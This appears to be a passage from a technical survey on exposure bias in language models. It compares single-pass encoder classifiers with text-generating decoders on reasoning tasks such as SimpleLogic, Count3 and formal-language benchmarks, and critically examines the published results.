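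On seven language-understanding tasks, the extra training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 77.3 to 81.6 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 86.3 to 87.5. The improvement depended on the content of the reasoning, since the larger model scored only 82.5 when Xu and colleagues paired questions with the wrong chains of thought. The classifiers handled 96 to 142 times as many questions per second as the same models writing a chain of thought. Each score comes from a single run, so the smallest gain, about half a point for a Qwen model, may be noise.

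A decoder can also classify without an added head. The software gives it a question and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the software reports "True", even though other tokens received most of the probability. The model makes only one prediction, from a prompt that a person wrote, so it never conditions on its own output and has no exposure bias here either.

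Scoring a longer answer option takes several predictions, but none of them is fed back into the model as input. To compare "Tom is asleep" with "Tom is awake", the software appends each option to the question and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens. When the model predicts "asleep", the prefix contains "Tom is" because the test writer put those words there. Teacher forcing does the same calculation during training.

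Option scoring has its own distortions. A wrong option may be something nobody would write after that question, so its later tokens follow an odd prefix. Longer options also tend to get lower totals because they multiply more probabilities. Neither problem depends on what the model itself would have written, which may partly explain why the low-precision Qwen3 models lost much less ability on questions scored this way than on tests where they had to write out an answer.

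*It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) similarly uses BERT-like encoders as classifiers by having them predict a masked word that stands for the answer. A one-word answer again takes a single step.

### Labels that depend on other labels

Feedback returns if the model has to write a label of several tokens. For example, the model that Hasan and colleagues trained on nurses' notes is based on T5, an encoder-decoder model, and writes out recommendations such as "Go to ED Now". If each word is one token, the regret for this label can range from $4\epsilon$ to $16\epsilon$. The risk is small when the first word nearly determines the label. The software could also remove the risk completely by scoring all 12 recommendations as options.

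*Predicting Through Generation* (2025) argues that generating the answer is worth the risk of exposure bias, because generated tokens retain more of the relevant information than one pooled vector does. It uses scheduled sampling to reduce that bias and reports better results than standard baselines on classification and on predicting numbers. This is compatible with the one-step argument, because a generator with a lower error per step can beat a classification head on a short answer even if its errors accumulate a little.

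The same problem exists in systems that write no text. Suppose software must decide whether a news report is about sport, whether it is about football, and whether it is about an injury. A classifier chain makes these decisions in a fixed order, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each, and every classifier receives the earlier labels as extra inputs. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017) explains that each classifier trains with the true earlier labels but must use predicted ones in practice. It suggests putting easy labels first, since later classifiers depend on them, and notes that a chain cannot help if the labels are unrelated.

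Each classifier in the chain makes one prediction from one input, so the mismatch comes from how the chain connects them. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) found that this mismatch can do serious harm, and tested a remedy called nested stacking, in which each classifier trains with earlier classifiers' predictions as inputs. Nested stacking helped mainly on datasets with many labels or low accuracy, where wrong predictions are common, and was not consistently better elsewhere.

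An error can spread from one label to the next without exposure bias. *A Transformer-based Autoregressive Decoder Architecture for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) describes a model that predicts a specific topic first and then the broader topic containing it. When the specific topic was wrong, the broader one was often wrong too, and the paper calls this exposure bias. In 852 cases, however, the broader topic was still right because it also contained the wrong specific topic. The model seems to have applied the hierarchy correctly to a wrong starting point, much as the path-star models followed the wrong arm to its end. Showing exposure bias would require evidence that the model applies the hierarchy less reliably after its own mistakes.

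A system can also produce many labels without feeding any of them back as input. Relation extraction turns a sentence into facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". Many systems do this in several connected steps and train the later steps on correct results from the earlier ones. *TPLinker* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) replaces these steps with one that labels all pairs of tokens at once, and describes the result as "immune from the exposure bias". The model in *Minimize Exposure Bias of Seq2Seq Models in Joint Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020) still writes each fact step by step, but in at most three steps, and no fact depends on the order of the others.

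### Classifiers that act

A label can also affect later inputs through the outside world. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, built a web agent that can act without generating text. At each step, a Qwen3-VL model processes the goal, a history of the agent's actions, and a screenshot with a numbered box on every button or field. Small classification heads then select one of eleven action types, a box and, if necessary, a text from a list. The next input depends on these selections, because a click may open a new page and the software adds each action to the history.

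The heads learned from demonstrations in which the demonstrator took every earlier action. This is behavior cloning, and the web agent can get into unfamiliar situations just as a driving model trained this way can.

Within a single action, the dependence is weaker. If the heads choose typing, only text fields compete as targets, so a wrong action type can force a wrong box. But the network computes the same box scores whatever the action type, so a wrong choice doesn't affect its computation until the next step.

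Gan and colleagues tested the agents on live websites, where an agent must deal with the results of its own actions. On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, heads trained together with a 4-billion-parameter generator completed 3.1% of the tasks on their own, while the generator completed 11.5% by writing out its actions. The heads cannot write new text, so they leave a question blank if it needs a written answer. Their lower score therefore does not show that they accumulate more errors.

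A combined system uses the heads when they are confident and the generator otherwise. It reduced generated tokens per step from 7.4 to 3.1, but success rose only from 12.5% to 13.8%. Errors within the short action strings were therefore probably not the main reason for failure. The whole improvement came from tasks that resembled ones in training, where success rose from 34.8% to 41.8%. On the other tasks, it fell from 4.2% to 3.4%.

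### Encoders that refine their own text

A model that fills in several blanks at once doesn't take its own output as input, but the words it picks may not fit together. Suppose half the sentences in a corpus are "Cats purr" and half are "Dogs bark". When both words are missing, a perfect model gives each possible word a probability of one half. If it draws the two words independently, about half of its sentences will be "Cats bark" or "Dogs purr". It can avoid this by filling in one word first and using it to predict the other, but then it is taking its own output as input.

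Masked diffusion language models resemble BERT, but they are trained with anywhere from a small part of a text to all of it masked. To generate an answer, the model starts with a prompt followed by a row of mask symbols. It predicts all the missing tokens, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats the process until no masks remain. Although attention is bidirectional throughout, the visible tokens of an answer come from the training text during training and from the model itself during generation.

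Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *MemDLM*, measured this mismatch by comparing two losses at the same proportion of masked tokens. Let $x_0$ be the correct answer, $x_t$ the same answer with some of its tokens masked, and $\hat{x}_t$ an answer that the model has filled in to the same extent, starting from masks alone:

$$L_{\text{static}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_t)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{seq}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid \hat{x}_t)\big]$$

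$$R_{\text{EB}}=\frac{L_{\text{seq}}}{L_{\text{static}}}$$

At the start of generation, every answer token is masked in both cases, so the ratio is 1, as the one-step argument requires. In a diffusion model with standard training, the ratio rose steeply as the model filled in its answer.

The ratio has a weakness, which Huszár's analysis of scheduled sampling makes clear, because its target is still the original answer even when the model has begun a different one. Suppose a model of the two-sentence corpus gives the fitting second word a probability of 99% and the other 1%. After the original first word, its loss is 0.01. When it writes the first word itself, it picks the other animal half the time, and the original second word then has a probability of only 1%. The average loss is 2.31, so the ratio is about 230, although the model continues its own words exactly as well as human ones.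 The problem is smaller when the prompt leaves little choice of answer. He and colleagues' EB-C avoids it by using a reference model to determine what should follow the actual preceding words.

The ratio also includes a difference in which positions are masked. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026) notes that training usually masks positions at random, while generation reveals them in an order that depends on the model's predictions or on a rule. An answer of 20 tokens has about a million possible mask patterns, but only 21 of them occur when a model fills it in strictly from left to right. The paper proposes training on the patterns that occur in generation. *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that generate one block at a time. Standard training masks parts of earlier blocks, which are complete during generation, and reveals parts of later blocks, which have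 not been generated yet.

Pei and colleagues' method adds a small set of temporary weights during training. It masks more of a partly masked text, then adjusts the temporary weights to restore first the newly masked part and then the full text. It updates the main model with these weights in place. After this training, the ratio rose much less steeply, even with the temporary weights switched off at test time. Training took about twice as long.

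All the visible tokens in this procedure still come from the training text, so the model isn't trained on its own mistakes. Its better results may come from using context better in general. On a test that requires following a variable through a text of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 94.8% without the temporary weights.

Another approach is to train on wrong tokens. LLaDA2.1, a diffusion model that can replace tokens it has already generated, is trained partly to correct random substitutions. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) objects that a random error such as "banana" in place of "France" only makes the model less certain, while the model's own errors are plausible and can mislead it. The paper proposes turning a suspicious token back into a mask, which the model saw in training, and predicting it again.

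### Training on intermediate answers

A model can use its own output as input without a large mismatch if training includes the same feedback. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, does this for puzzles such as Sudoku. It is a network of only two layers that repeatedly revises a complete answer. It keeps three things: the question $x$, the current answer $y$, and a set of internal vectors $z$ for intermediate results. Training on one puzzle proceeds as follows:

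1. The network updates $z$ six times from $x$, $y$ and the previous $z$, and then updates $y$ from $y$ and $z$. It does all this three times.
2. The software compares the new answer with the correct solution and adjusts the parameters.
3. The new $y$ and $z$ become the starting point for the next round, with no correction.

There are up to 16 such rounds. The network has to improve the answer it has produced, whereas teacher forcing would replace a wrong answer with the correct one before the next round. As in DAgger, the inputs come from the model's own behavior and the targets from an expert. A Sudoku has only one solution, so the target stays correct whatever the network has filled in, which avoids the wrong targets of scheduled sampling.

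Some mismatch remains because training moves on to another puzzle as soon as an extra output predicts that the answer is correct, while testing always runs all 16 rounds. In the model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, training on difficult Sudokus took fewer than two rounds on average. Later test rounds can therefore start from kinds of answers that were rare in training.

The 7-million-parameter model with attention solved 74.7% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 85.3% of a set of large mazes. A version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes. A 27-million-parameter network that predicted the answer directly solved no Sudokus or mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of the model's predecessor in which training over several rounds raised accuracy on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 19% to 39%. Feeding answers back can therefore help a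 lot when a model has learned to improve them.

This kind of revision is harder to build into ordinary text generation. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) gave the model a causal mask, trained it to predict the next character, and stopped it from carrying $y$ and $z$ over from one pass to the next. It got only 10% to 12% of the characters right when adding numbers, copying strings or reversing them. An ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation copied and reversed perfectly. Failing to copy a short string is too basic an error to blame on exposure bias, and the adapted model had also lost the original's bidirectional attention and carried-over answers.

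### Mismatches that a classifier keeps

The one-step argument assumes that training and test inputs come from the same source. When they don't, the classifier faces distribution shift. A model trained on short logic puzzles about animals may do badly on long ones about contracts. Butoi and colleagues test the effect of such a shift by giving their classifiers longer strings than those in training.

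Distribution shift can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 20%, so that 100 questions produce 20 errors on average, but one error still does not cause another. The shift also does not depend on the classifier. A researcher can fix the test questions in advance and give every model the same ones, whereas two text generators that tend to choose different tokens soon continue from different prefixes.

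BERT-style models have a further mismatch between pretraining and classification, because their pretraining inputs contain mask symbols that are usually absent from the texts they later classify. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. They passed the same 5 million tokens through the model with and without masks and counted how many dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation in the vectors. The count was generally lower without masks, especially in the deeper layers, so some dimensions were used only for mask symbols.

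Meng and colleagues attribute this to the role of mask symbols. All mask symbols start with the same vector apart from their positions, but by the last layer their vectors must predict thousands of different words, which takes many dimensions. Using a simplified network, Meng and colleagues prove that the vectors of real words cannot cover all of these dimensions. Fine-tuning must then train the remaining dimensions from scratch on a small dataset or leave them unused.

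Meng and colleagues keep mask symbols out of the encoder. During pretraining, the encoder processes only the visible words, and a small second network predicts the missing ones from its output. They discard this second network before fine-tuning. The resulting models did consistently better than ordinary masked pretraining on standard tests of language understanding and question answering. Devlin and colleagues had earlier tried not masking every word chosen for prediction. According to Meng and colleagues, this gives real words little extra training, which may be why it hardly helped BERT.

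The mask mismatch is between pretraining and fine-tuning. Neither the labeled fine-tuning examples nor the test questions contain masks, so the classifier's final training matches its use. Unused dimensions can make its single prediction less accurate, but that prediction never becomes an input.

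## Encoders and decoders compared on reasoning tasks

A single-pass classifier has no exposure bias, but that doesn't show that it reasons better than a model that generates its answers. In several studies that compare encoders and decoders directly, the models also differ in attention direction, training task or answer format, each of which can change the result.

### Reasons for testing reasoning with a classifier

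*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using encoders in logical deduction. First, every token can use the whole input in every layer, so the model can combine the premises in whatever order they appear. In a decoder, the tokens of a rule cannot use facts that come later. Roy and colleagues call this argument informal. Second, a small encoder answers in a fraction of a second.

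Butoi and colleagues train classifiers for a different reason. They want to compare neural networks with formal language theory, which is about machines that accept or reject strings.

Classification also has two practical advantages. For many logic puzzles, a program can compute the correct label exactly, so nobody has to judge a written argument. And a classification head always outputs one of the permitted labels, whereas a text generator may write something that the scoring software can't parse.

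Studies comparing encoders and decoders on reasoning tasks rarely cite exposure bias as a reason to prefer encoders. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Butoi and colleagues mention it. Roy and colleagues do say that decoders accumulate "local noise", but they mean noise in the model's internal vectors, not errors in its text. Hasan and colleagues name exposure bias as a problem, but they decided against models like BERT because these need a separate classification head and aren't built to write explanations. The TPLinker paper promotes its model's immunity to exposure bias but does not test reasoning.

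### Deduction from facts and rules

Roy and colleagues describe their subject as causal reasoning, but they test deduction. Their questions follow SimpleLogic, a format from 2022 whose designers found that BERT could do well on it by exploiting statistical patterns. Each question has facts, rules and a query. In one example, the facts are "Batman is kind" and "Batman is generous", and there are two rules:

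- kind and generous imply helpful
- helpful implies friendly

The query is "Batman is friendly". The first rule shows that Batman is helpful and the second that he is friendly, so the label is 1 (true). If the facts did not include "Batman is generous", the first rule would not apply and the label would be 0 (false). A query counts as false whenever the facts and rules do not prove it.

The depth of a question is the smallest number of rules needed to reach the query. Here the depth is two. At depth 0, the query is already among the facts. A program generates the questions, works out the labels and records each proof. It also makes false queries harder to spot, for example by adding rules that lead nowhere or by replacing a condition with a similar word that appears among the facts.

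The training set has 40,000 questions in ordinary words, 5,000 at each depth from 0 to 7. The two test sets have 3,600 questions each, 300 at each depth from 0 to 11, so a third of the test questions are deeper than any in training. One test set uses ordinary words, and the other replaces them with random characters, so "kind" might become "a#d}". This keeps the logic the same but removes any meaning in the words that could help or mislead the model.

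Roy and colleagues fine-tuned four models and tested several larger ones without fine-tuning. BART and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, which write their answers.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary words | Accuracy, random characters | Hours per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 71% | 61% | 0.17 |
| BART, 139 million | 74% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Flan-T5, 250 million | 76% | 54% | 0.45 |
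| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 73% | 53% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 64% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, not fine-tuned | 93% | 65% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 90.6 |

The four fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on ordinary words, with BERT the lowest. On random characters BERT was the most accurate, eight points ahead of Qwen3, the only decoder-only model in this group. Roy and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned encoders and encoder-decoders are better for cheap, robust deduction over a few steps, and that decoders match them only at great size and cost.

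GPT-5 made almost no mistakes, even at depth 11 with random characters. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's architecture, but Roy and colleagues assume it is decoder-only. If so, writing a long chain of thought before the label did not prevent it from solving these problems.

Each test set has 3,600 questions, so the hours in the table roughly equal the seconds per question. BERT needed about a sixth of a second per question, Qwen3 five seconds and GPT-5 a minute and a half. The figures for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude are only estimates because they include the delays of a remote service on unknown hardware. GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first and needed about half a second per question, which suggests that most of GPT-5's time went into its chain of thought.

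Roy and colleagues also divide accuracy by hours to measure efficiency, which gives 388 for BERT and 1.1 for GPT-5. This measure rewards speed too much. A program that guessed at random would be right half the time almost instantly, and so would score higher than every model in the table.

### Where BERT's lead comes from

Averaging the published results over ranges of depth shows where the two models differ:

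| Depth | BERT, words | Qwen3, words | BERT, random characters | Qwen3, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 76.3% |
| 1 to 7 | 75.5% | 80.1% | 62.1% | 52.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 56.7% | 57.8% | 51.7% | 47.5% |

On questions deeper than those in training, the two models were about equally accurate with ordinary words, and neither was much better than chance with random characters. BERT's advantage comes from the shallower random-character questions. The results therefore don't support the claim that the encoder generalizes better to longer proofs.

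Even at shallow depths, BERT's results are odd for a model that applies rules one at a time. With ordinary words, it got 65% of queries right at depth 1 but 80% at depth 6. At depth 1, it labeled almost two-thirds of the false queries as true.

The labels are also unbalanced, because every query at depth 0 is true. A program that always answered "true" would get 54% on the random-character test. BART, Flan-T5 and Qwen3 scored within about a point of that. BERT did better, but it answered "true" 78% of the time, while Qwen3 answered "false" more often than "true".

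To compare models without depending on such preferences, Roy and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true query higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold above which a score counts as "true".

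| Model | AUROC, ordinary words | AUROC, random characters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BART | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

BERT ties with Qwen3 on random characters, where BERT was more accurate, and is far ahead on ordinary words, even though Qwen3 was slightly more accurate there.

Qwen3's 0.50 cannot describe the same scores that produced its labels. On ordinary words, it labeled 72% of the true queries true and at most 25% of the false ones. Suppose it did so by comparing a score with a threshold. A random true query would then be above the threshold 72% of the time, and a random false query would be below it at least 75% of the time. Whenever both happen, the true query has the higher score, so the AUROC must be at least

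$$0.72\times 0.75=0.54$$

It would normally be well above this minimum. Roy and colleagues don't explain how they computed a ranking score for a model that writes its answer, so neither the gap on ordinary words nor the tie on random characters is strong evidence.

### Unusable answers

Another part of the difference comes from invalid answers. BERT's classification head always gave a valid label, while fine-tuned Qwen3 did so for 91.6% of the questions in ordinary words and 92.2% of those in random characters. The published figures for each class show that invalid answers were counted as wrong.

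Excluding the answers without a label raises Qwen3's accuracy from 73% to 80% on ordinary words and from 53% to 57% on random characters, which would put it nine points ahead of BERT on the first test and only four behind on the second. This probably overstates its accuracy slightly, since Qwen3 may have failed to produce a label mostly on hard questions. But failing to write "0" or "1" is different from failing to deduce the answer, and scoring the two labels as options would have avoided the problem.

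Unusable answers may also explain Claude's strange results. Roy and colleagues retried failed calls up to five times and then recorded a 0, which is also the label for "false". They attribute most failures to service errors. On random characters, with five worked examples in the prompt, Claude got only 47% of the depth-0 questions right, even though the answer is listed among the facts. GPT-4.1 got all of them right. At depth 1, Claude labeled every false query correctly but only 52% of the true ones, as would happen if about half the calls failed and were recorded as 0. Claude's 65% may therefore be a poor measure of its ability to reason about random characters.

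### A proof before the label

Exposure bias could have affected Qwen3 because of how Roy and colleagues trained it. According to their appendix, they fine-tuned all the models for three epochs on the proof and the final label. At inference, Qwen3 had to predict the label from its own proof, so a mistake in the proof could lead to a wrong label.

The experiment cannot show how often this happened, because Roy and colleagues report only the final result, not Qwen3's accuracy after correct proofs. The appendix also doesn't explain how BERT, which writes no text, learned from the proofs. If the two models received different training signals, the comparison is even harder to interpret.

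Some of the evidence suggests causes other than exposure bias. BERT, which cannot have exposure bias, also lost accuracy on random characters and was close to chance from depth 7 on. The change from words to random strings is a distribution shift that affects both kinds of model. The models were also pretrained differently, and they tokenize unfamiliar strings differently, which could make "a#d}" harder for one model than for another.

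Roy and colleagues looked for a deeper cause by treating the models' internal vectors for successive reasoning steps as points on a path and comparing how the path curves at different depths. From depth 6 to depth 11, the curvature changed least in BERT and most in Qwen3. They take this as a sign that BERT keeps applying one rule. But BERT's accuracy on ordinary words fell from 80% to 53% over the same depths, so stable curvature did not lead to correct answers.

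A better test would add a classification head to the same decoder, as Xu and colleagues did in their work on dual-head distillation. They also cite Gemma Encoder, which turns a decoder into an encoder by removing the causal mask and adding a classification head. Comparing the original decoder with both modified versions on SimpleLogic would separate the effect of the mask from the effect of writing an answer.

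### Changing only the attention

Ewer and colleagues isolated the effect of the causal mask by training encoders and decoders of the same size on next-token prediction. Their encoder, ENTP, generates text from its own output as a decoder does, so any advantage it has must come from full attention and not from avoiding exposure bias.

They designed a counting task, Count3, to bring out the difference. Given a list of $n$ numbers, the model has to count the pairs that, together with the last number, add up to a multiple of $n$. The answer is the remainder when this count is divided by $n$:

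$$\mathrm{Count3}(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\Big|\big\{(i,j): x_i+x_j+x_n\equiv 0 \!\!\pmod n\big\}\Big| \bmod n$$

For the list 0, 1, 1, $n$ is 3 and the last number is 1. A pair qualifies if its sum plus 1 is a multiple of 3. Only 1 + 1 works, and the two ones can form four ordered pairs, since a position may pair with itself. Four divided by three leaves a remainder of 1, so the next number is 1. The list is now 0, 1, 1, 1. Because it has four numbers, the sums have to be multiples of 4, so the model can't reuse the earlier count.

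This is difficult for a decoder because it computes each token's vector before it has the later tokens. When the third number arrives, the vectors for the first two are already fixed and contain no information about the new number or the new length. An encoder recomputes every vector for each new token, so every position can use the new number and length.

Ewer and colleagues prove that an encoder of fixed size can compute Count3 for lists of length up to $n$, if the precision of its numbers grows slowly with $n$. They also prove that a decoder with vectors of fixed size needs a number of layers that grows in proportion to $n$. The second proof depends on a plausible conjecture that no algorithm can compute Count3 with much less time and memory than known algorithms.

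In the experiments, each list began with 16 random numbers and continued by the Count3 rule to a length of 64. A small encoder learned the rule almost perfectly. Decoders learned roughly which numbers were common but not the rule. A decoder with full attention over just the first 16 numbers did slightly better but still failed. The decoders' training loss stayed high even though every training prefix was correct, so exposure bias cannot be the cause of their failure.

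Ewer and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger decoders, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and GPT-4o, on Count3. Both struggled, even though the prompt included a short program for the task. Llama-3 learned a simpler version that required counting single numbers instead of pairs, with the same style of prompt, so the prompt was not the obstacle. BERT learned the full task when they fine-tuned it as a next-token predictor.

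A decoder could still compute Count3 if it first wrote a chain of thought about as long as the list, and Ewer and colleagues give a program for this. The written steps make up for the missing attention because later tokens can store results that depend on the last number. But the answer then depends on text the model wrote itself, so on such tasks a decoder can't get the computation it needs without giving up the protection from exposure bias that comes with answering at once.

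Count3 is an extreme case, because Ewer and colleagues designed it to make decoders fail. In a related task with a fixed divisor, where the pairs are combined with the first number instead of the last, both kinds of model were right more than 99% of the time. Ewer and colleagues also prove that neither architecture can express everything the other can. A decoder can compute some functions exactly that no encoder of this kind can, although the proof concerns arbitrary vectors as inputs, not tokens.

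The encoder's advantage was smaller on language. After training on web text, the encoder had a perplexity of 104.6 on new text, compared with 110.5 for the decoder. Ewer and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 10,000 examples from CLUTRR, a set of short stories used to test whether a model can work out how two people are related. Averaged over three runs, the error rate was 0.5% for the encoder and 0.9% for the decoder. The difference was larger than the variation between runs, but both models had almost solved the task. When trained to add numbers, the encoder needed fewer examples and did better on numbers longer than those in training.

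Frydenlund's path-star experiments also favored encoders on small graphs, but they changed the training task as well as the attention. ENTP is better evidence that full attention helps by itself, though Ewer and colleagues consider ENTP currently too inefficient for practical use.

### Matched training at larger scale

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and decoders that had much more training. The models, called Ettin, were built in pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair have the same number and size of layers and learn from the same data. They differ only in their attention and training task, which is predicting masked words for the encoder and predicting the next token for the decoder.

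The encoders did better than the decoders on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Encoders were also better at finding relevant documents for a search query.

Weller and colleagues then tried to turn each kind of model into the other by training it further on the opposite task. After 50 billion more tokens, the converted decoders were still about as far behind the encoders on MNLI as before. They improved a lot on document search but still scored slightly lower than the original encoders, with 41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters.

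Decoders scored higher on average on tasks designed for text generators. Weller and colleagues tested encoders on these tasks by adding mask symbols to the end of the text and having the model fill them in one by one. There were some exceptions, such as ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder 33.6.

Two harder tests show how much the form of the answer matters. They compared the largest models, the original decoder and an encoder converted into a decoder.

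| Test | Original decoder | Decoder converted from an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science questions from MMLU, multiple choice | 27.0 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K, written solutions to mathematics problems | 32.0 | 18.9 |

Both models generate text from left to right, so the difference comes from their earlier training. The model that began as an encoder was better at choosing an answer and worse at writing one, so which model looks better depends on the test. The multiple-choice result needs some caution, because 27% is barely above the 25% expected by chance on questions with four options.

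The advantage of encoders may also depend on the amount of training. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether encoders should begin as decoders and, according to Weller and colleagues, found that learning next-token prediction first and masked words afterward was better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the smaller training set of 100 billion tokens. A decoder gets a training signal from every token, but an encoder gets one only from the masked tokens, which were 30% of the total for most of Ettin's training. With little data, the decoder may therefore have learned more. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied the amount of data enough to confirm it or rule it out.

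### The training task without generation

Classifiers can differ even when none of them takes its own output as input. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on nine classification datasets, for tasks such as recognizing the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news story. These are not reasoning tasks, but they systematically varied model size and the amount of training data across 2,835 runs.

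They compared an encoder with a classification head against several models trained to predict the text as well as the label:

- A decoder with the label first computes how probable the text is after each possible label and picks the label that makes it most probable.
- A decoder with the label last predicts the label after the text, in one step.
- A masked-word model fills in the blank in "The label is", followed by a mask symbol.
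- A diffusion model also fills in a masked label, but it trains on texts with varying amounts of masking.

None of these methods can have exposure bias when it classifies, not even the label-first decoder, which only scores existing text.

With one layer, only the encoder improved much as the training set grew. With 12 layers and few examples, the label-first decoder and the diffusion model did better than the encoder. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the text makes better use of scarce labels. With 12 layers and plenty of data, the masked-word model did best. It has the same kind of attention as the encoder, so the difference in performance must come from the training task.

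They also damaged the test texts to find how much damage each model could tolerate before its score dropped by a tenth. With 12 layers, the encoder could lose 51% of the tokens, the label-first decoder 38% and the diffusion model 54%. When random tokens replaced the originals, the limits were 32%, 29% and 36%. The encoder's probabilities were also reliable with any amount of training data, so labels it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

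These results make it risky to attribute a difference between BERT and Qwen3 to their architectures. Either kind of model can come out ahead, depending on the training task, model size, and number of labeled examples. Kasa and colleagues deliberately left out pretrained models, so their rankings may not carry over to BERT and Qwen3.

### Matching the test to the theory

Even if text generators made no errors, Butoi and colleagues would still have had a reason to use classifiers. Formal language theory sorts languages into levels by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognize the regular languages at the bottom, such as the set of all strings with an odd number of ones. Higher levels require memory that grows with the string. A recognizer takes a string and accepts or rejects it, so the levels do not directly apply to machines that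 turn one string into another.

Earlier experiments had often ignored the difference between recognizing strings and producing them. Butoi and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues, which tested networks on producing output strings and then related the results to the hierarchy levels for recognizers. This kind of test gives evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Butoi and colleagues therefore built FLaRe, a benchmark of 18 languages for networks trained as classifiers.

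Half the strings in each dataset belong to the language. A quarter are random strings outside it, and the last quarter are made incorrect by small changes to correct strings, such as inserting or deleting one symbol. Without these altered strings, a network could often reject incorrect strings just because they look unlike correct ones.

They trained transformers with a causal mask, simple recurrent networks, and LSTMs (recurrent networks with an added memory cell). Each model had about 64,000 parameters. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500. The table shows mean accuracy over ten runs for some of the languages.

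| Language | A string belongs if | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | It begins and ends with the same symbol | 99% | 60% | 83% |
| Majority | It has more ones than zeros | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Parity | It has an odd number of ones | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| Modular Arithmetic | The result at the end of a calculation is right | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| Binary Addition | The sum at the end is right | 64% | 74% | 74% |

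The recurrent networks beat the transformer on most languages. Even in the best of 40 runs, with longer strings available to select the model, no network perfectly solved any language beyond the regular languages and Majority. Classifying in one pass does not enable a transformer to count ones reliably.

Because a single label provides little information to learn from, Butoi and colleagues also tried adding other training tasks, such as predicting the next symbol in correct strings. The added tasks helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on the label alone worked best more often than any other option.

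Delétang and colleagues tested networks on producing strings and found that transformers struggled on Even Pairs while recurrent networks excelled. Butoi and colleagues tested networks on judging strings and found the reverse. The form of the task may not be the only cause of the difference, since the two studies also used different network designs.

In another task, Cycle Navigation, a string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. Recurrent networks had solved a related task perfectly when they only had to output the digit. As classifiers, all three kinds of network reached at most 93% accuracy. Their worst mistakes were on strings with the right format but the wrong digit, so most of their accuracy came from checking the format rather than following the moves.

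## What an encoder classifier's score leaves out

An encoder classifier avoids exposure bias, but it can still label logic questions correctly without doing the intended reasoning, as on Cycle Navigation. Its fixed number of layers also limits how many deduction steps it can perform in one pass.

### A test that BERT can solve but does not learn

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimpleLogic, the question format that Roy and colleagues later used. The questions require no outside knowledge and their wording never varies, so only the logic can be difficult. Each question uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six reasoning steps to answer.

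Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT is powerful enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query, and each later layer applies the rules whose conditions already hold. For the question about Batman, one layer would add "helpful" and the next would add "friendly". The last layer also passes the result to the classification token. They proved that a model built this way with $n$ layers can solve every question that needs at most $n-2$ steps, and their 12-layer version made no mistakes on questions that needed up to 10 steps.

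Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training would find parameters that work as well. They used two programs to generate questions. The "rules first" program picks facts and rules at random and works out the label. The "labels first" program marks every adjective as true or false and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either program can produce any SimpleLogic question, but some questions are much more common with one than with the other. They generated 560,000 questions with each program and trained a separate BERT on each set.

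| Training questions | Test questions | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
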